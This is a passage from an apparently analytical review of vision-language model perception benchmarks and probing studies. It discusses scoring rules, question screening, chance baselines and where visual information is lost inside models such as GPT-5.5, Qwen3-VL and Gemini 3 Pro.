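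A reply could be marked as failed without being a refusal. In the BLINK paper's appendix, the marking instructions for GPT-3.5 include an example of a failed reply that goes through all the options and concludes that none is correct. A model could easily conclude the same about two jigsaw pieces. The joined images may also have confused Qwen-VL-Max, because the prompt asked for "the second image" or "the third image" and the strips between the images were black, like the missing corner. But the open models got the same kind of joined picture, and most of them scored near 50%. Fu and colleagues do not explain Qwen-VL-Max's score.

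Later tests don't settle the question, because they use other models. *The Cost of Language* limited answers to fixed letters, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model from the same company, scored 55.3%. A weak model that cannot give an unusable reply would be expected to score near 50%. The set-ups also vary. *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision* (2025) describes the same 150 questions as having three options, although BLINK offers two.

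### Choosing a piece and restoring the order

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jigsaw-Puzzles*, tested 24 models on puzzles made from 1,100 photos. Their tasks go from choosing a single piece to arranging a whole picture:

- Missing piece: choose which of four pieces fills a gap. In the hard version, the wrong pieces look similar to the right one.
- Piece localization: decide which of two gaps a piece came from, or which of four in the hard version.
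- Connection: judge whether two quarters of a photo belong side by side, one above the other, or not next to each other.
- Anomaly detection: find out whether one quarter has been rotated or mirrored, and which one.
- Order restoration: choose the right arrangement of four shuffled quarters from four options.
- Order generation: write out the arrangement without any options.

Three people did the tasks on a subset of 220 photos. Order generation used only this subset, but the model scores below for the other tasks are for all 1,100 photos. On those tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the subset were within five points of its scores on the full set.

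| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing piece, easy | 25% | 95.00% | 99.91% | 99.55% |
| Missing piece, hard | 25% | 89.18% | 97.18% | 100.00% |
| Piece localization, easy | 50% | 61.55% | 78.82% | 95.45% |
| Piece localization, hard | 25% | 53.45% | 61.09% | 91.36% |
| Connection | 33% | 41.09% | 59.36% | 93.18% |
| Anomaly detection | 28% | 53.18% | 70.00% | 97.27% |
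| Order restoration | 25% | 31.55% | 73.64% | 97.73% |
| Order generation | 4% | – | 30.00% | 94.09% |

Strong models choose a missing piece about as well as people do, but they do much worse when they have to work out how pieces fit together. A model can often choose a missing piece by its content, since a piece of sky doesn't belong in the middle of a street. To arrange four pieces, it has to judge which edges meet. Gemini 2.5 Pro got that right in only 59.36% of the connection questions, which may explain the gap.

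The options also make order restoration much easier than it looks. There are 24 ways to arrange four pieces, and the wrong options are three random picks from the other 23. Suppose a model can place only one piece, say the top left one, and guesses the rest. Only 5 of the 23 wrong arrangements put that piece in the right place, so it can usually rule out most of the options. Its expected score is

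(816 × 1 + 765 × ½ + 180 × ⅓ + 10 × ¼) / 1,771 ≈ 71%

Here 1,771 is the number of ways to pick three wrong arrangements from 23, and the four terms cover the cases in which none, one, two or all three of them remain possible. Without options, the same model would score 17% by guessing among six arrangements. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.91% on the subset with options and 30.00% without, so the higher score doesn't show that it can usually reconstruct a picture, even one cut into just four pieces.

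### Larger puzzles

In *JigShape*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on puzzles of 16 to 256 pieces. The pieces have tabs and matching hollows, like a real jigsaw's, because square pieces of plain sky would be interchangeable. The model gets one picture showing all the pieces, numbered and the right way up, and has to give each piece's row and column in the finished puzzle.

On four-by-four puzzles, GPT-5.5 placed 69.65% of the pieces correctly and solved 26.40% of the puzzles completely. Random placement would get 6.25% of the pieces right. Claude Opus 4.8 placed 8.50% correctly, and xAI's Grok 4.2 placed 11.97% correctly with reasoning turned on. Li and colleagues describe both results as chance level. Over 250 puzzles, the differences from 6.25% are too large to be luck, but each amounts to less than one extra correct piece per puzzle.

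GPT-5.5's score fell to 4.37% on eight-by-eight puzzles and 0.67% on twelve-by-twelve ones. A solver that used only the flat sides of the border pieces would do better. It would place all four corners correctly, because two flat sides fix a corner's position. One flat side shows which edge a piece belongs on but not where, and putting an edge's pieces in random order gets one right on average, so the four edges add four more. Placing the middle pieces at random adds one. The average total is nine correct pieces whatever the size of the puzzle, which is 14% of the pieces at eight by eight and 6% at twelve by twelve.

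| Puzzle | Pieces | Correct on average, GPT-5.5 | Using only flat sides | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 11.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 2.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 12 × 12 | 144 | 1.0 | 9 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 beats this strategy by about two pieces on the smallest puzzle. On the larger ones, it does worse than a solver that ignores the picture, the tabs and the hollows. Piece size is unlikely to be the cause, because the picture grows with the puzzle and each piece takes up about the same number of pixels. More likely, the model loses track of the pieces or misreads their outlines when there are many.

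Li and colleagues also cut the four-by-four puzzles into plain rectangles, and GPT-5.5 placed only 23.90% of the pieces. They conclude that it relies mainly on the shapes of the pieces and less on what is printed on them. Flat sides could account for much of that reliance, since they no longer show which pieces belong on the border when every piece is a rectangle. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are no longer their makers' best models, so current ones may do better. Conventional puzzle-solving programs can handle thousands of pieces.

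## Tests built from tasks that people find easy

BLINK adapted long-standing research problems, but many perception tests from 2025 and 2026 start from questions that ordinary people answer easily and current models get wrong. These tests are good at finding failures, but a model's score depends heavily on how the makers chose the questions.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) is the most explicit example of a test built from tasks that people find easy. Each of its 2,876 questions had to pass five checks: the wording was clear, there was one correct answer, the image alone settled it, ordinary people could solve it, and nobody could answer it from the text without the image. To pass the fourth check, a question had to be answered correctly by three adults, working independently, within 60 seconds. Su and colleagues then ran models on the surviving questions and removed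 those that the models already solved. They do not report which models they used, how often a model had to answer a question correctly for it to be removed, or how many questions they removed.

### What removing solved questions does to a score

Suppose a team collects 100 questions that people can answer. Model A always gets 60 of them right, has a 50% chance on each of another 30, and never gets the other 10 right, so its average accuracy is 75%. The team runs model A once and removes every question it gets right. On average, this removes the 60 reliable questions and 15 of the uncertain ones, leaving a test of 25 questions. Model A still has a 50% chance on each of 15 of these and never gets the other 10 right.

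| Questions | Model A, one try | Model A, any of three tries right |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 75% | 86% |
| The remaining 25 | 30% | 53% |

The model is the same in both rows. Model B is also right 75% of the time on the full pool but has trouble with different questions. It might get 15 of the remaining 25 right in one try, or 60%, which is twice model A's score. Screening puts whichever model the team used for it at a disadvantage.

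Screening also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong for 2 of the 100 questions, a model that reads the images correctly fails both, so both stay in the test and their share rises from 2% to 8%. The three human reviewers are a good safeguard against this. In one HumanSightBench question, the text in a comic-style bubble reads "cirto", and four models wrote "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all twelve tries. Without independent human readings, the models' agreement would suggest that the key was wrong.

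The human check also selects questions, since reviewers approved only those they answered correctly. A new group of people would probably miss a few. Su and colleagues do not give an overall human score.

The best model on HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6%. It failed three times in a row on each of about 990 questions that ordinary people can answer. The score doesn't show how often it fails on visual questions that people find easy in general, because nobody knows how many easier questions the screening removed.

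### Three tries for each model

HumanSightBench counts a question as solved if any of a model's three tries is right. If a model has probability p of being right on each independent try, it solves the question with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

If GPT-6 Astra had the same chance of answering each question correctly, a score of 65.6% would mean that it was right in only about 30% of single tries. If it were always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, its single-try accuracy would also be 65.6%. The true figure lies between the two. Extra tries help when the model's answers vary, but not when it repeats the same mistake. When asked how many rings in an image had the same colour as a marked ring, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, and the correct answer was 106. When asked which way a fox was looking, it answered "toward the observer" all three times, although the fox was looking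 left.

The rule was stricter for people, since all three reviewers had to be right. The comparison therefore favors the models, which makes their low scores stronger evidence of weakness.

| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| Relative orientation and frames of reference | 108 | 23.1% | 56.5% |
| Mirror images | 64 | 50.0% | 79.7% |
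| Line tracing | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| All 21 abilities | 2,876 | 37.2% | 65.6% |

The overall score is a poor measure of how well models judge depth or position, because 70.9% of the questions test reading text or interpreting shapes and charts. Part of the jump between the two OpenAI models could also come from screening, if GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models Su and colleagues used to screen questions. Most of the jump is probably real, though, because the same two models got 30.0% and 53.6% in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which selected its questions by human agreement and scored a single try.

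The models are weakest at counting by a wide margin. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions, and in an earlier round with a slightly different set of models, all eight failed 61.8% of them on every try. Some of these questions may not be easy for people either. Counting 106 rings in 60 seconds leaves just over half a second per ring, and a person must also skip the rings of other colours. It is hard to see how three reviewers all reached 106 in time unless the rings form a pattern that lets people multiply.

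### Generating the questions instead

ActiveVision, introduced in *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026), avoids the screening problem by generating its questions. A program draws random shapes, curves or dots, which fixes the exact answer. OpenAI's image generator, GPT-image-2, then redraws the picture as a realistic scene. For example, tangled loops become ropes on driftwood, and a chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints. The test has 17 kinds of task that people cannot solve with one glance. Some require scanning the whole image to count things, some require following a path, and others require looking back and forth between two regions to compare details.

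Three people got 80, 82 and 83 of the 85 questions right, an average of 96.1%, and took about 34 seconds per question. Their scores show that the redrawing rarely changed an answer. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 9 questions right, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3 right.

The test has 85 questions, so GPT-5.5's underlying accuracy could be between about 6% and 19%, and the order of the models is uncertain. If each of the twelve right answers from GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had been equally likely to come from either model, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about 15% of the time. The gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance, even with only three human participants.

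ActiveVision requires an exact answer, so a count that is off by one scores zero. A more lenient rule would have helped the models with counting, where their totals rose with the true number but fell further short as scenes became more crowded. It would have done little for path-following. Three tasks require an ordered list of what lies along a curve, and the models never produced a complete list in 270 attempts. Most attempts went wrong within the first one or two steps. When the models had to name the differences between two panels, they mostly reported none. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every difference.

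Zhang and colleagues did not filter out questions that models solve, but they chose kinds of task that a model should fail if it relies on a single description of the image. The score of 10.6% is therefore not an average over everyday visual tasks either.

### Ruling out answers without the image

A low score is informative about vision only if the questions depend on the image, and most of these tests check this in some way. GPT-5.5 got 2 of ActiveVision's 85 questions right without the image, and also got 2 right with the image but no reasoning. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% when Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos. It scored only 2.4% on the questions about still images, so it could rarely guess the answers to those.

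*BLINK-Twice* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a successor in spirit to BLINK, uses pairs of similar images that need different answers to the same question. A model that answers from expectation rather than from the image gets at most one of each pair right. *BLINK-Twice* tested 20 models on seven types of visual challenge and found that looking at the image repeatedly improved performance across models. This fits the premise of ActiveVision, but it doesn't show how much repeated looking would help on tasks as hard as Zhang and colleagues' path-following.

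### Comparisons with children

Two tests from January 2026 compare models with children. One of them, BabyVision, has 388 questions, including mazes, hidden shadows, paper folding and counting stacked blocks. In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) used children's textbooks and visual development tests to choose which skills to cover, then collected images from the internet and had annotators write the questions. Sixteen adults answered all 388 and scored 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 49.7% over three runs, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%.

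Chen and colleagues gave only 20 of the questions to children, who were in four groups of 20, aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a gap of about four questions on this short version. It scored above the average three-year-old, so three-year-olds must have missed more than a fifth of the questions on average. This result doesn't support Chen and colleagues' description of the tasks as effortless even for three-year-olds.

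*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has ten tasks of 50 multiple-choice questions each, including jigsaws, path tracing, clock reading and finding hidden figures. Only three children, aged six and seven, took the full test. They averaged 95.32 out of 100, while GPT-5, the best of 20 models, scored 67.33. The weakest models scored about 25, which suggests four options per question. If so, GPT-5 covered 60% of the distance from chance to the children's score, close to the 55% that GPT-5.1 covered on BLINK. GPT-5 did worst on tracking, scoring 48.00 against the children's 95.78.

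A sample of three children is enough to show that a six-year-old can do these tasks, but too small to show how well six-year-olds typically do. Neither test supports giving a model a "visual age", because the models' strengths are too uneven. In BabyVision, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.9% on logic patterns and 13.2% on connecting lines.

### Sorting failures by cause

Humanity's Sixth Sense (October 2026) has 522 questions about images and short videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars or why a person stops running after a bus. Guo and colleagues excluded questions of pure perception, which they define as those whose answer is obvious in a close-up of the right part of the image. Three rounds of human review reduced 3,466 draft questions to the final 522. Twenty people scored 93.1%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Claude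 Opus 5.5 scored 44.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40.8%.

The team then sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to latent inference, which means working out something the image doesn't show directly, and 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts. The most common causes were:

| Cause | Family | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a decisive visual cue | Latent inference | 21% |
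| Mistaking an object, person or role | Perception | 20% |
| Misjudging which way something faces | Perception | 12% |
| Misjudging size or fit | Perception | 12% |
| Reading an overlap in the picture as alignment in space | Perception | 9% |
| Misjudging motion or the order of events | Latent inference | 8% |
| Misjudging a hidden quantity | Latent inference | 7% |

The division between the families is debatable. The largest cause, missed visual cues, arguably belongs under perception because the cues are in the image. Moving it there would raise perception's share to 74%. A test by Guo and colleagues also supports the move. When models ran as agents that could re-inspect the image, missed cues fell from 154 to 110, a steeper drop than for mistaken objects, facing direction or size. Overlap errors hardly changed (102 and 101), which suggests that a closer look does not recover depth.

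Facing direction, size and overlap account for a third of the failures, even though the test was designed to avoid pure perception. But weaker models gave most of the wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra failed only about 240 questions, less than 3% of the total, so these shares may not describe the best models well.

Total scores also hide differences between leading models on individual skills. On questions about whether someone or something can physically reach a place, GPT-6 Astra scored 22% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, both at their highest settings. This difference needs more evidence, because it is an extreme case among eleven skills and the percentages are consistent with a set of only 27 questions. However, it matches Dan's results on CueClash, where GPT-5.5 was also worse than Opus 5.5 at judging whether objects fit through gaps.

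### Which gaps hold up

The headline scores cannot be compared across tests because the tests differ in scoring rules, human baselines and the help they allow.

| Test | Questions | People | Best model without tools | When a question counts as solved | Best model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidVis | 500 | 3 children, 95.3% | GPT-5, 67.3% | Right option | Not tested |
| BabyVision | 388 | 16 adults, 94.1% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 49.7% | Average of three tries | Claude Fable 5, 90.5% |
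| ActiveVision | 85 | 3 people, 96.1% | GPT-5.5, 10.6% | One try, exact answer | Claude Fable 5, 50.6% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 522 | 20 people, 93.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | One try, every criterion met | GPT-6 Astra, 59.3% (388 questions) |
| HumanSightBench | 2,876 | No overall score | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6% | Any of three tries right | Not tested |

The scoring rule alone can move a result by tens of points. If Gemini 3 Pro were equally likely to answer every BabyVision question correctly, its score would rise from 49.7% to 87% under the any-of-three rule. Model settings also matter. Wang and colleagues ran models with default settings, so their KidVis result may understate GPT-5's ability. The leading models on BabyVision, ActiveVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense ran at their highest reasoning effort. On HumanSightBench, some models received resized images and others the originals, while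 the human reviewers could zoom in.

Tools make the largest difference. The 90.5% on BabyVision comes from a table that Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, published in July with its K3 model. The table lists five models that could run Python code, with scores from 81.2% to 90.5%. The gap to adults had shrunk from 44 points in January to less than 4. The table has no scores without Python, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from tools and how much from better models. BabyVision's questions have also been public since January, and developers could have trained on them or on similar puzzles.

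The same five models scored 47.2% to 59.7% on PerceptionBench, Kimi's own test. Su and colleagues say its questions are based on an analysis of how models fail, so the low scores are partly a result of the design. As models solve one set of questions, test makers can collect another from whatever the models still get wrong, so new tests can keep producing low scores even while models improve rapidly.

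Models do poorly at counting and at following long paths, and both weaknesses appear on tests with different designs. In counting, GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5% on a screened set of questions in HumanSightBench, but GPT-5.5 also got only 3 of 25 questions right on ActiveVision's scanning tasks, which involve no screening. The best model score on BabyVision's block-counting questions was 20.5%, while adults answered them perfectly. On ActiveVision's path tasks, GPT-5.5 got 1 of 25 right, and the best agent, Fable 5 with code, got 10. Shorter paths have become much easier, judging by GPT-6 Astra's 84.0% on HumanSightBench's line-tracing questions, although that figure rests on 25 questions with three tries each.

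The evidence on both weaknesses is already some months out of date. GPT-6 Astra has no published score on ActiveVision, and none of the papers on these tests covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model. Because GPT-6 Astra scored 28 points higher on HumanSightBench than GPT-5.6 Sol, scores from the middle of 2026 are weak evidence of what the newest models get wrong.

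## Where the visual information is lost

A vision-language model can answer a question about an image wrongly for several reasons. The image encoder may not capture the detail the question depends on, or the language model may fail to use a detail that the encoder did capture. The model may have the information but answer based on what is typical of similar scenes. It may also be unable to examine several places in an image one after another, as a person does when counting. More than one of these explanations can apply, and the evidence favours different ones for different tasks.

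### Details that the encoder misses

The language model never receives the pixels, so any detail that an encoder trained on captions fails to keep is lost for good.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for visual differences missed by CLIP, the encoder that most open vision-language models used at the time. They turned photos into vectors with CLIP and with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. They compared each encoder's vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and kept pairs of photos that scored above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2. These photos look clearly different, but CLIP gives them almost the same vector.

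The team wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as which way a dog is facing. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly. Random guessing would earn credit for 25% of pairs, and only GPT-4V and Gemini did better. LLaVA, an open model with a CLIP encoder, scored 5.5%. A score so far below chance fits the encoder explanation, because a model that can't tell two images apart gives the same answer for both, and one of those answers is wrong whenever the images need opposite answers to the same question.

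Changing the encoder also helped. When Tong and colleagues gave LLaVA image tokens from both CLIP and DINOv2, its score rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and it followed instructions as well as before. Raising the image resolution more than doubled the number of image tokens but brought the score only to 6.0%. Larger CLIP-type encoders did not reliably do better. In a test of matching images to descriptions, the best of ten got 39.3% of pairs right, and the largest, with five billion parameters, got 33.3%.

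The main objection is that the team chose the pairs because CLIP confused them, so they are evidence that the gaps exist but not of how many everyday errors come from them. The team also selected the pairs using one vector for each whole photo, whereas LLaVA receives a vector for every patch, and the patch vectors may differ even when the whole-photo vectors match. Adding DINOv2 improved the newer LLaVA-1.5 by only 3.3 points, or five pairs out of 150.

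Tong and colleagues also found that CLIP and the full models were weak on the same kinds of visual pattern. The correlation was above 0.7 for two models with CLIP encoders. But the comparison covered only nine kinds of pattern, so a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The shared weaknesses may also arise because some patterns are hard for any system.

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues), a later study of three models with CLIP encoders, was more favourable to CLIP. It found that CLIP's vectors contain information about meaning that the language model can read directly. This information is less useful for judging position, however.

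### How a linear probe works

Researchers can check an encoder's output, or any later stage of a model, with a linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Linsley and colleagues trained on the internal vectors of image networks. To test for relative depth, for example, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on images in which the nearer of two objects, A and B, is known, and record the vectors at one layer.
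2. Average the vectors of the image tokens that cover A, do the same for B, and subtract B's average from A's. The result is a list of differences, d.
3. Find a weight for each number in d, plus a constant b, so that the formula below gives a high probability when A is nearer and a low one when B is nearer.
4. Test the probe on new images.

p(A is nearer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·d + b))

Here w·d means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results. Suppose d has only three numbers, 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2, the weights are 2, −1 and 0, and b is 0. The sum is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the formula gives a probability of 88% that A is nearer. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Training the probe changes only the weights and the constant b, not the model.

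To read a quantity such as distance, researchers fit the probe's weighted sum to the true distances. They report R², the share of the variation in those distances that the probe's predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose that for each pair of objects, A and B, a model stores how much nearer A is (x) and how much lower A is in the picture (y). A probe that reads x always identifies the nearer object. If the model answers from y alone, it is wrong whenever the nearer object is higher in the picture, and changing x wouldn't change its answer.

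A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If nearer objects are usually lower in the training images, the probe may learn an object's height in the picture instead of its depth, so the training images must vary height independently of depth. A probe with thousands of weights and few training examples can also fit noise. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on shuffled answers.

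A poor probe result does not prove that the information is missing. Zou and Marttinen probed Qwen3-VL-8B for depth order and got 74.0% right just before the merger and 99.7% right just after it. The merger works only from the encoder's output, so the depth order must already have been there, in a form that the probe, a weighted sum, could not extract well. In Gemma-4-12B, which has no separate encoder, the probe got 66.0% right at the language model's input and close to 100% after the first layer.

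### Information that the language model does not use

If a probe can read the right answer from the encoder's output but the full model still gets the question wrong, the fault probably lies in a later stage. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed two small open models on their touching-circles and crossing-lines tasks. They concluded that the encoders' output contained enough information to answer and that most of it survived the projector, but the language models did not turn it into correct answers.

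Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made the same comparison on tasks that included depth and visual correspondence. They answered the questions directly from the encoders' vectors and then put the questions to the full open models, which did much worse, often near chance. *Hidden in plain sight* tests three possible causes:

- The visual information might fade on its way through the model. It stayed readable throughout.
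- The prompt might be unsuitable. The researchers trained up to ten extra vectors to go with the prompt, which helped a little, but the benefit levelled off after one to five.
- The language model might use the information badly. The researchers trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, and training the language model helped most. It also did most to reduce the models' bias towards particular answer letters.

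The conclusion that the language model is the main bottleneck is plausible, but the training experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The language model usually has far more parameters than the other two parts, so it has more room to learn a new task even if the original fault was elsewhere. The comparison with direct readouts is also uneven, because a readout built for one task doesn't have to understand a question or choose a letter.

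Probes at successive stages show that models lose information in different places. *Response Wide Shut?* compares four stages on Pascal VOC, a dataset of photos of everyday objects:

| Model | Probe of the encoder | Probe of the projector | Probe at the answer stage | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 57.6% | 38.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 70.0% |

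*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that BLIP-2 lost most of the visual information inside the language model, while InstructBLIP lost most of it at the final step, which turns internal vectors into words. It also found that encoders lacked information about how objects are arranged, which lowered scores on spatial tasks. So encoders may still explain errors about arrangement, even if they don't explain errors in naming objects.

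The evidence on geometry is also mixed. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models can judge how steeply a textured surface slopes. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder, a probe could recover the slant almost perfectly from the first layer onwards (R² of at least 0.992), but hardly at all from the raw patch vectors (R² of 0.031). The study locates the fault at the point where the encoder's output passes to the language model.

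*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders, including those in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, using two views of each object. The probes recovered counts and facts about local structure well but seldom recovered complete answers to two harder tasks. The standard probes used the average of the patch vectors in a view, which blurs where each feature was. A low score may therefore be partly due to the averaging and not only to the encoder.

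Another test supports the language-model explanation without using probes. In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe each image in one conversation and answer questions from its own descriptions in another. The model did much better this way than when it answered from the images. The images showed everyday objects in one of four positions, so a short caption could record everything needed to answer the questions, whereas GPT-4V's captions for BLINK left out some of the information needed.

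### Depth and layout inside open models

Zou and Marttinen's probe gives the clearest case of a model failing to use depth information that it encodes. They trained the probe on scenes in which neither apparent size nor height in the frame predicted depth, so it couldn't learn either shortcut. In generated scenes where height in the frame was misleading, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 42.8% of questions correctly, while the probe identified the correct depth order from the model's image tokens 99.0% of the time. The gap was much smaller on photos with misleading height, where the model got 75.0% right and the probe 82.6%.

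They then changed the model's vectors to test whether its answers depend on this information. If the probe read A as nearer, whether or not that was correct, they pushed A's tokens along the probe's direction and B's tokens the opposite way.

| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, size misleading | 50.2% | 90.8% |
| Generated, height misleading | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| Photos, size misleading | 77.5% | 78.9% |
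| Photos, height misleading | 75.0% | 80.6% |
| Photos, both cues right | 89.2% | 87.9% |

Pushing in random directions had little effect, so the direction matters. But the push was large. In the generated scenes, the added vector was as long as an average token's entire vector. The result shows that the language model can respond to a strong depth signal, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on a faint one. The method also worked poorly in some other models. On photos with misleading size cues, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 57.4%, and InternVL3-38B's did not change.

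Dan extended probing from depth order to the whole floor plan, using 7,002 objects in 1,252 CueClash scenes and two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe predicted each object's distance and sideways position from the average vector of the image tokens covering it. For comparison, Dan trained the same kind of probe on the exact pixel measurements of the picture.

| Source of the layout | R² for depth | R² for sideways position | Depth-to-width ratio |
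|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pixel measurements | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, internal vectors | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, internal vectors | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Map drawn by Qwen3-VL-4B | – | – | 0.25 |
| Map drawn by Qwen3-VL-8B | – | – | 0.31 |

Object positions can therefore be read from inside the language model about as accurately as from exact measurements of the picture. Yet the depth-to-width ratio in the maps the models draw is only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true ratio. The models judged only 61.8% and 63.3% of the true-or-false statements correctly from the picture.

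The internal vectors are no better than the picture despite their higher R² for depth, because a more flexible method reached 0.95 from the same pixel measurements. The probe's ratio of about 1 is also weak evidence about the model, since training a probe on the true layout does not push it to squash depth. Dan also told the probe which tokens belonged to each object, while the models had to find the objects themselves and draw maps without training for that task. Some of the squashing may come from that lack of training.

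Dan also edited the vectors to test whether the models use this information. Swapping the two objects' depths in the vectors, at four times the natural size of the change, flipped 6.7% to 8.8% of the answers about which object was closer. Random edits of comparable size flipped 2.1% to 2.9%. The answers therefore depend on the depth signal, but only weakly. The edits can't show whether the signal represents depth or height in the picture, because the two are closely tied in these scenes.

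### Answers from expectations

A model trained on millions of ordinary photos and captions could learn that lamps are above tables and that things higher in a photo are farther away, then answer from those patterns even when the image contradicts them.

Some expectations don't depend on the image, such as the preference for "near" over "far" that Liu and colleagues found in most models. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that the right answer changed, and many models kept their old answer. Memorising the original illusions could explain this, but the study also lists low resolution and tangled visual representations as possible causes.

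Other expectations do depend on the image, such as that the larger-looking object is nearer. When Min and colleagues made the farther object in their tunnel scenes larger and the nearer one smaller, models that relied on apparent size did worse.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) traces some spatial answers to the position codes attached to image patches. The experiment mirrored these codes without changing the pixels, so a patch on the left carried the code for the right. Mirroring the encoder's codes changed at least 99% of answers about left and right, while mirroring the language model's codes changed at most 1.5%. The paper also found that when Qwen2.5-VL's depth answers followed the rule that higher means farther, they depended on the encoder's height codes. This suggests the rule uses positions recorded by the encoder, even if the language model learned to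 apply it.

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, warn that probes can overstate what a model gets from an image. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, using the real images and then plain grey ones.

| Direction | Probe | Model with the image | Model with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
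| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The model used the image to tell left from right, since its accuracy fell to chance without it. The probe did best on above and below, but the model's answers there were no better with the image than without it. Strengthening the "above or below" direction inside the model raised accuracy from 59% to 79%. The gain was almost the same with grey images, so the change had mainly strengthened a guess rather than recovered visual knowledge. The model recognised about 99% of the "above" cases and only 40% of the "below" ones.

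Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe was detecting the model's preference for "above", but a fixed preference can't fully explain its 94.1% accuracy. About 69% of the correct answers were "below", so a probe with no information about individual questions would score about 69% at best. The probe must have detected something that varied between questions, which could be the object names or visual information that the model then didn't use. Testing the probe itself on grey images helps to separate these possibilities. When Zou and Marttinen tested their depth probe this way, its accuracy on photos with misleading height fell from 82.6% to 40.3%, so their probe was using the image.

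On questions about whether one object was in front of or behind another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored below chance with the image and roughly at chance without it. Liao and colleagues interpret this as the model using a real depth signal backwards. They found the same three patterns across 14 models, and rewording the question as "closer or farther" did not help. But the same models used depth correctly in other tests, so the reversal may depend partly on how this benchmark frames its questions.

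### Looking at several places in turn

People can take in a few objects at a glance, but they count a larger group by moving their attention from one object to the next. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, argue that models lack this ability and reason through a sequence of words instead of repeated looks at the image. If so, models should do worst on the questions that take people longest.

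The study tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL. In one task, five of six drawings followed a geometric rule, such as two lines meeting at a right angle, and the model had to find the exception. Across 37 rules, models were less accurate on the ones that took people longer, with a correlation of −0.73 between model accuracy and human response time. In a second task, models counted one to eight shapes, and the correlation was −0.97. A third task, judging whether a rotated letter was mirrored, showed the same pattern.

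When shapes overlapped, giving each one its own colour improved the models' counts. Budny and colleagues predicted this because a model can list "the red one, the blue one" in words but has no such labels for identical shapes.

However, people's response times rise with any kind of difficulty, not just the need for serial processing. Overlapping shapes take people longer to count, but they are also harder for an encoder to separate. In the geometric task, models tended to do worse on the rules where people made more mistakes (a correlation of 0.75). The results fit a problem with serial processing but don't rule out one with the individual looks. On ActiveVision's path-following tasks, models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, which suggests that even a single look often fails.

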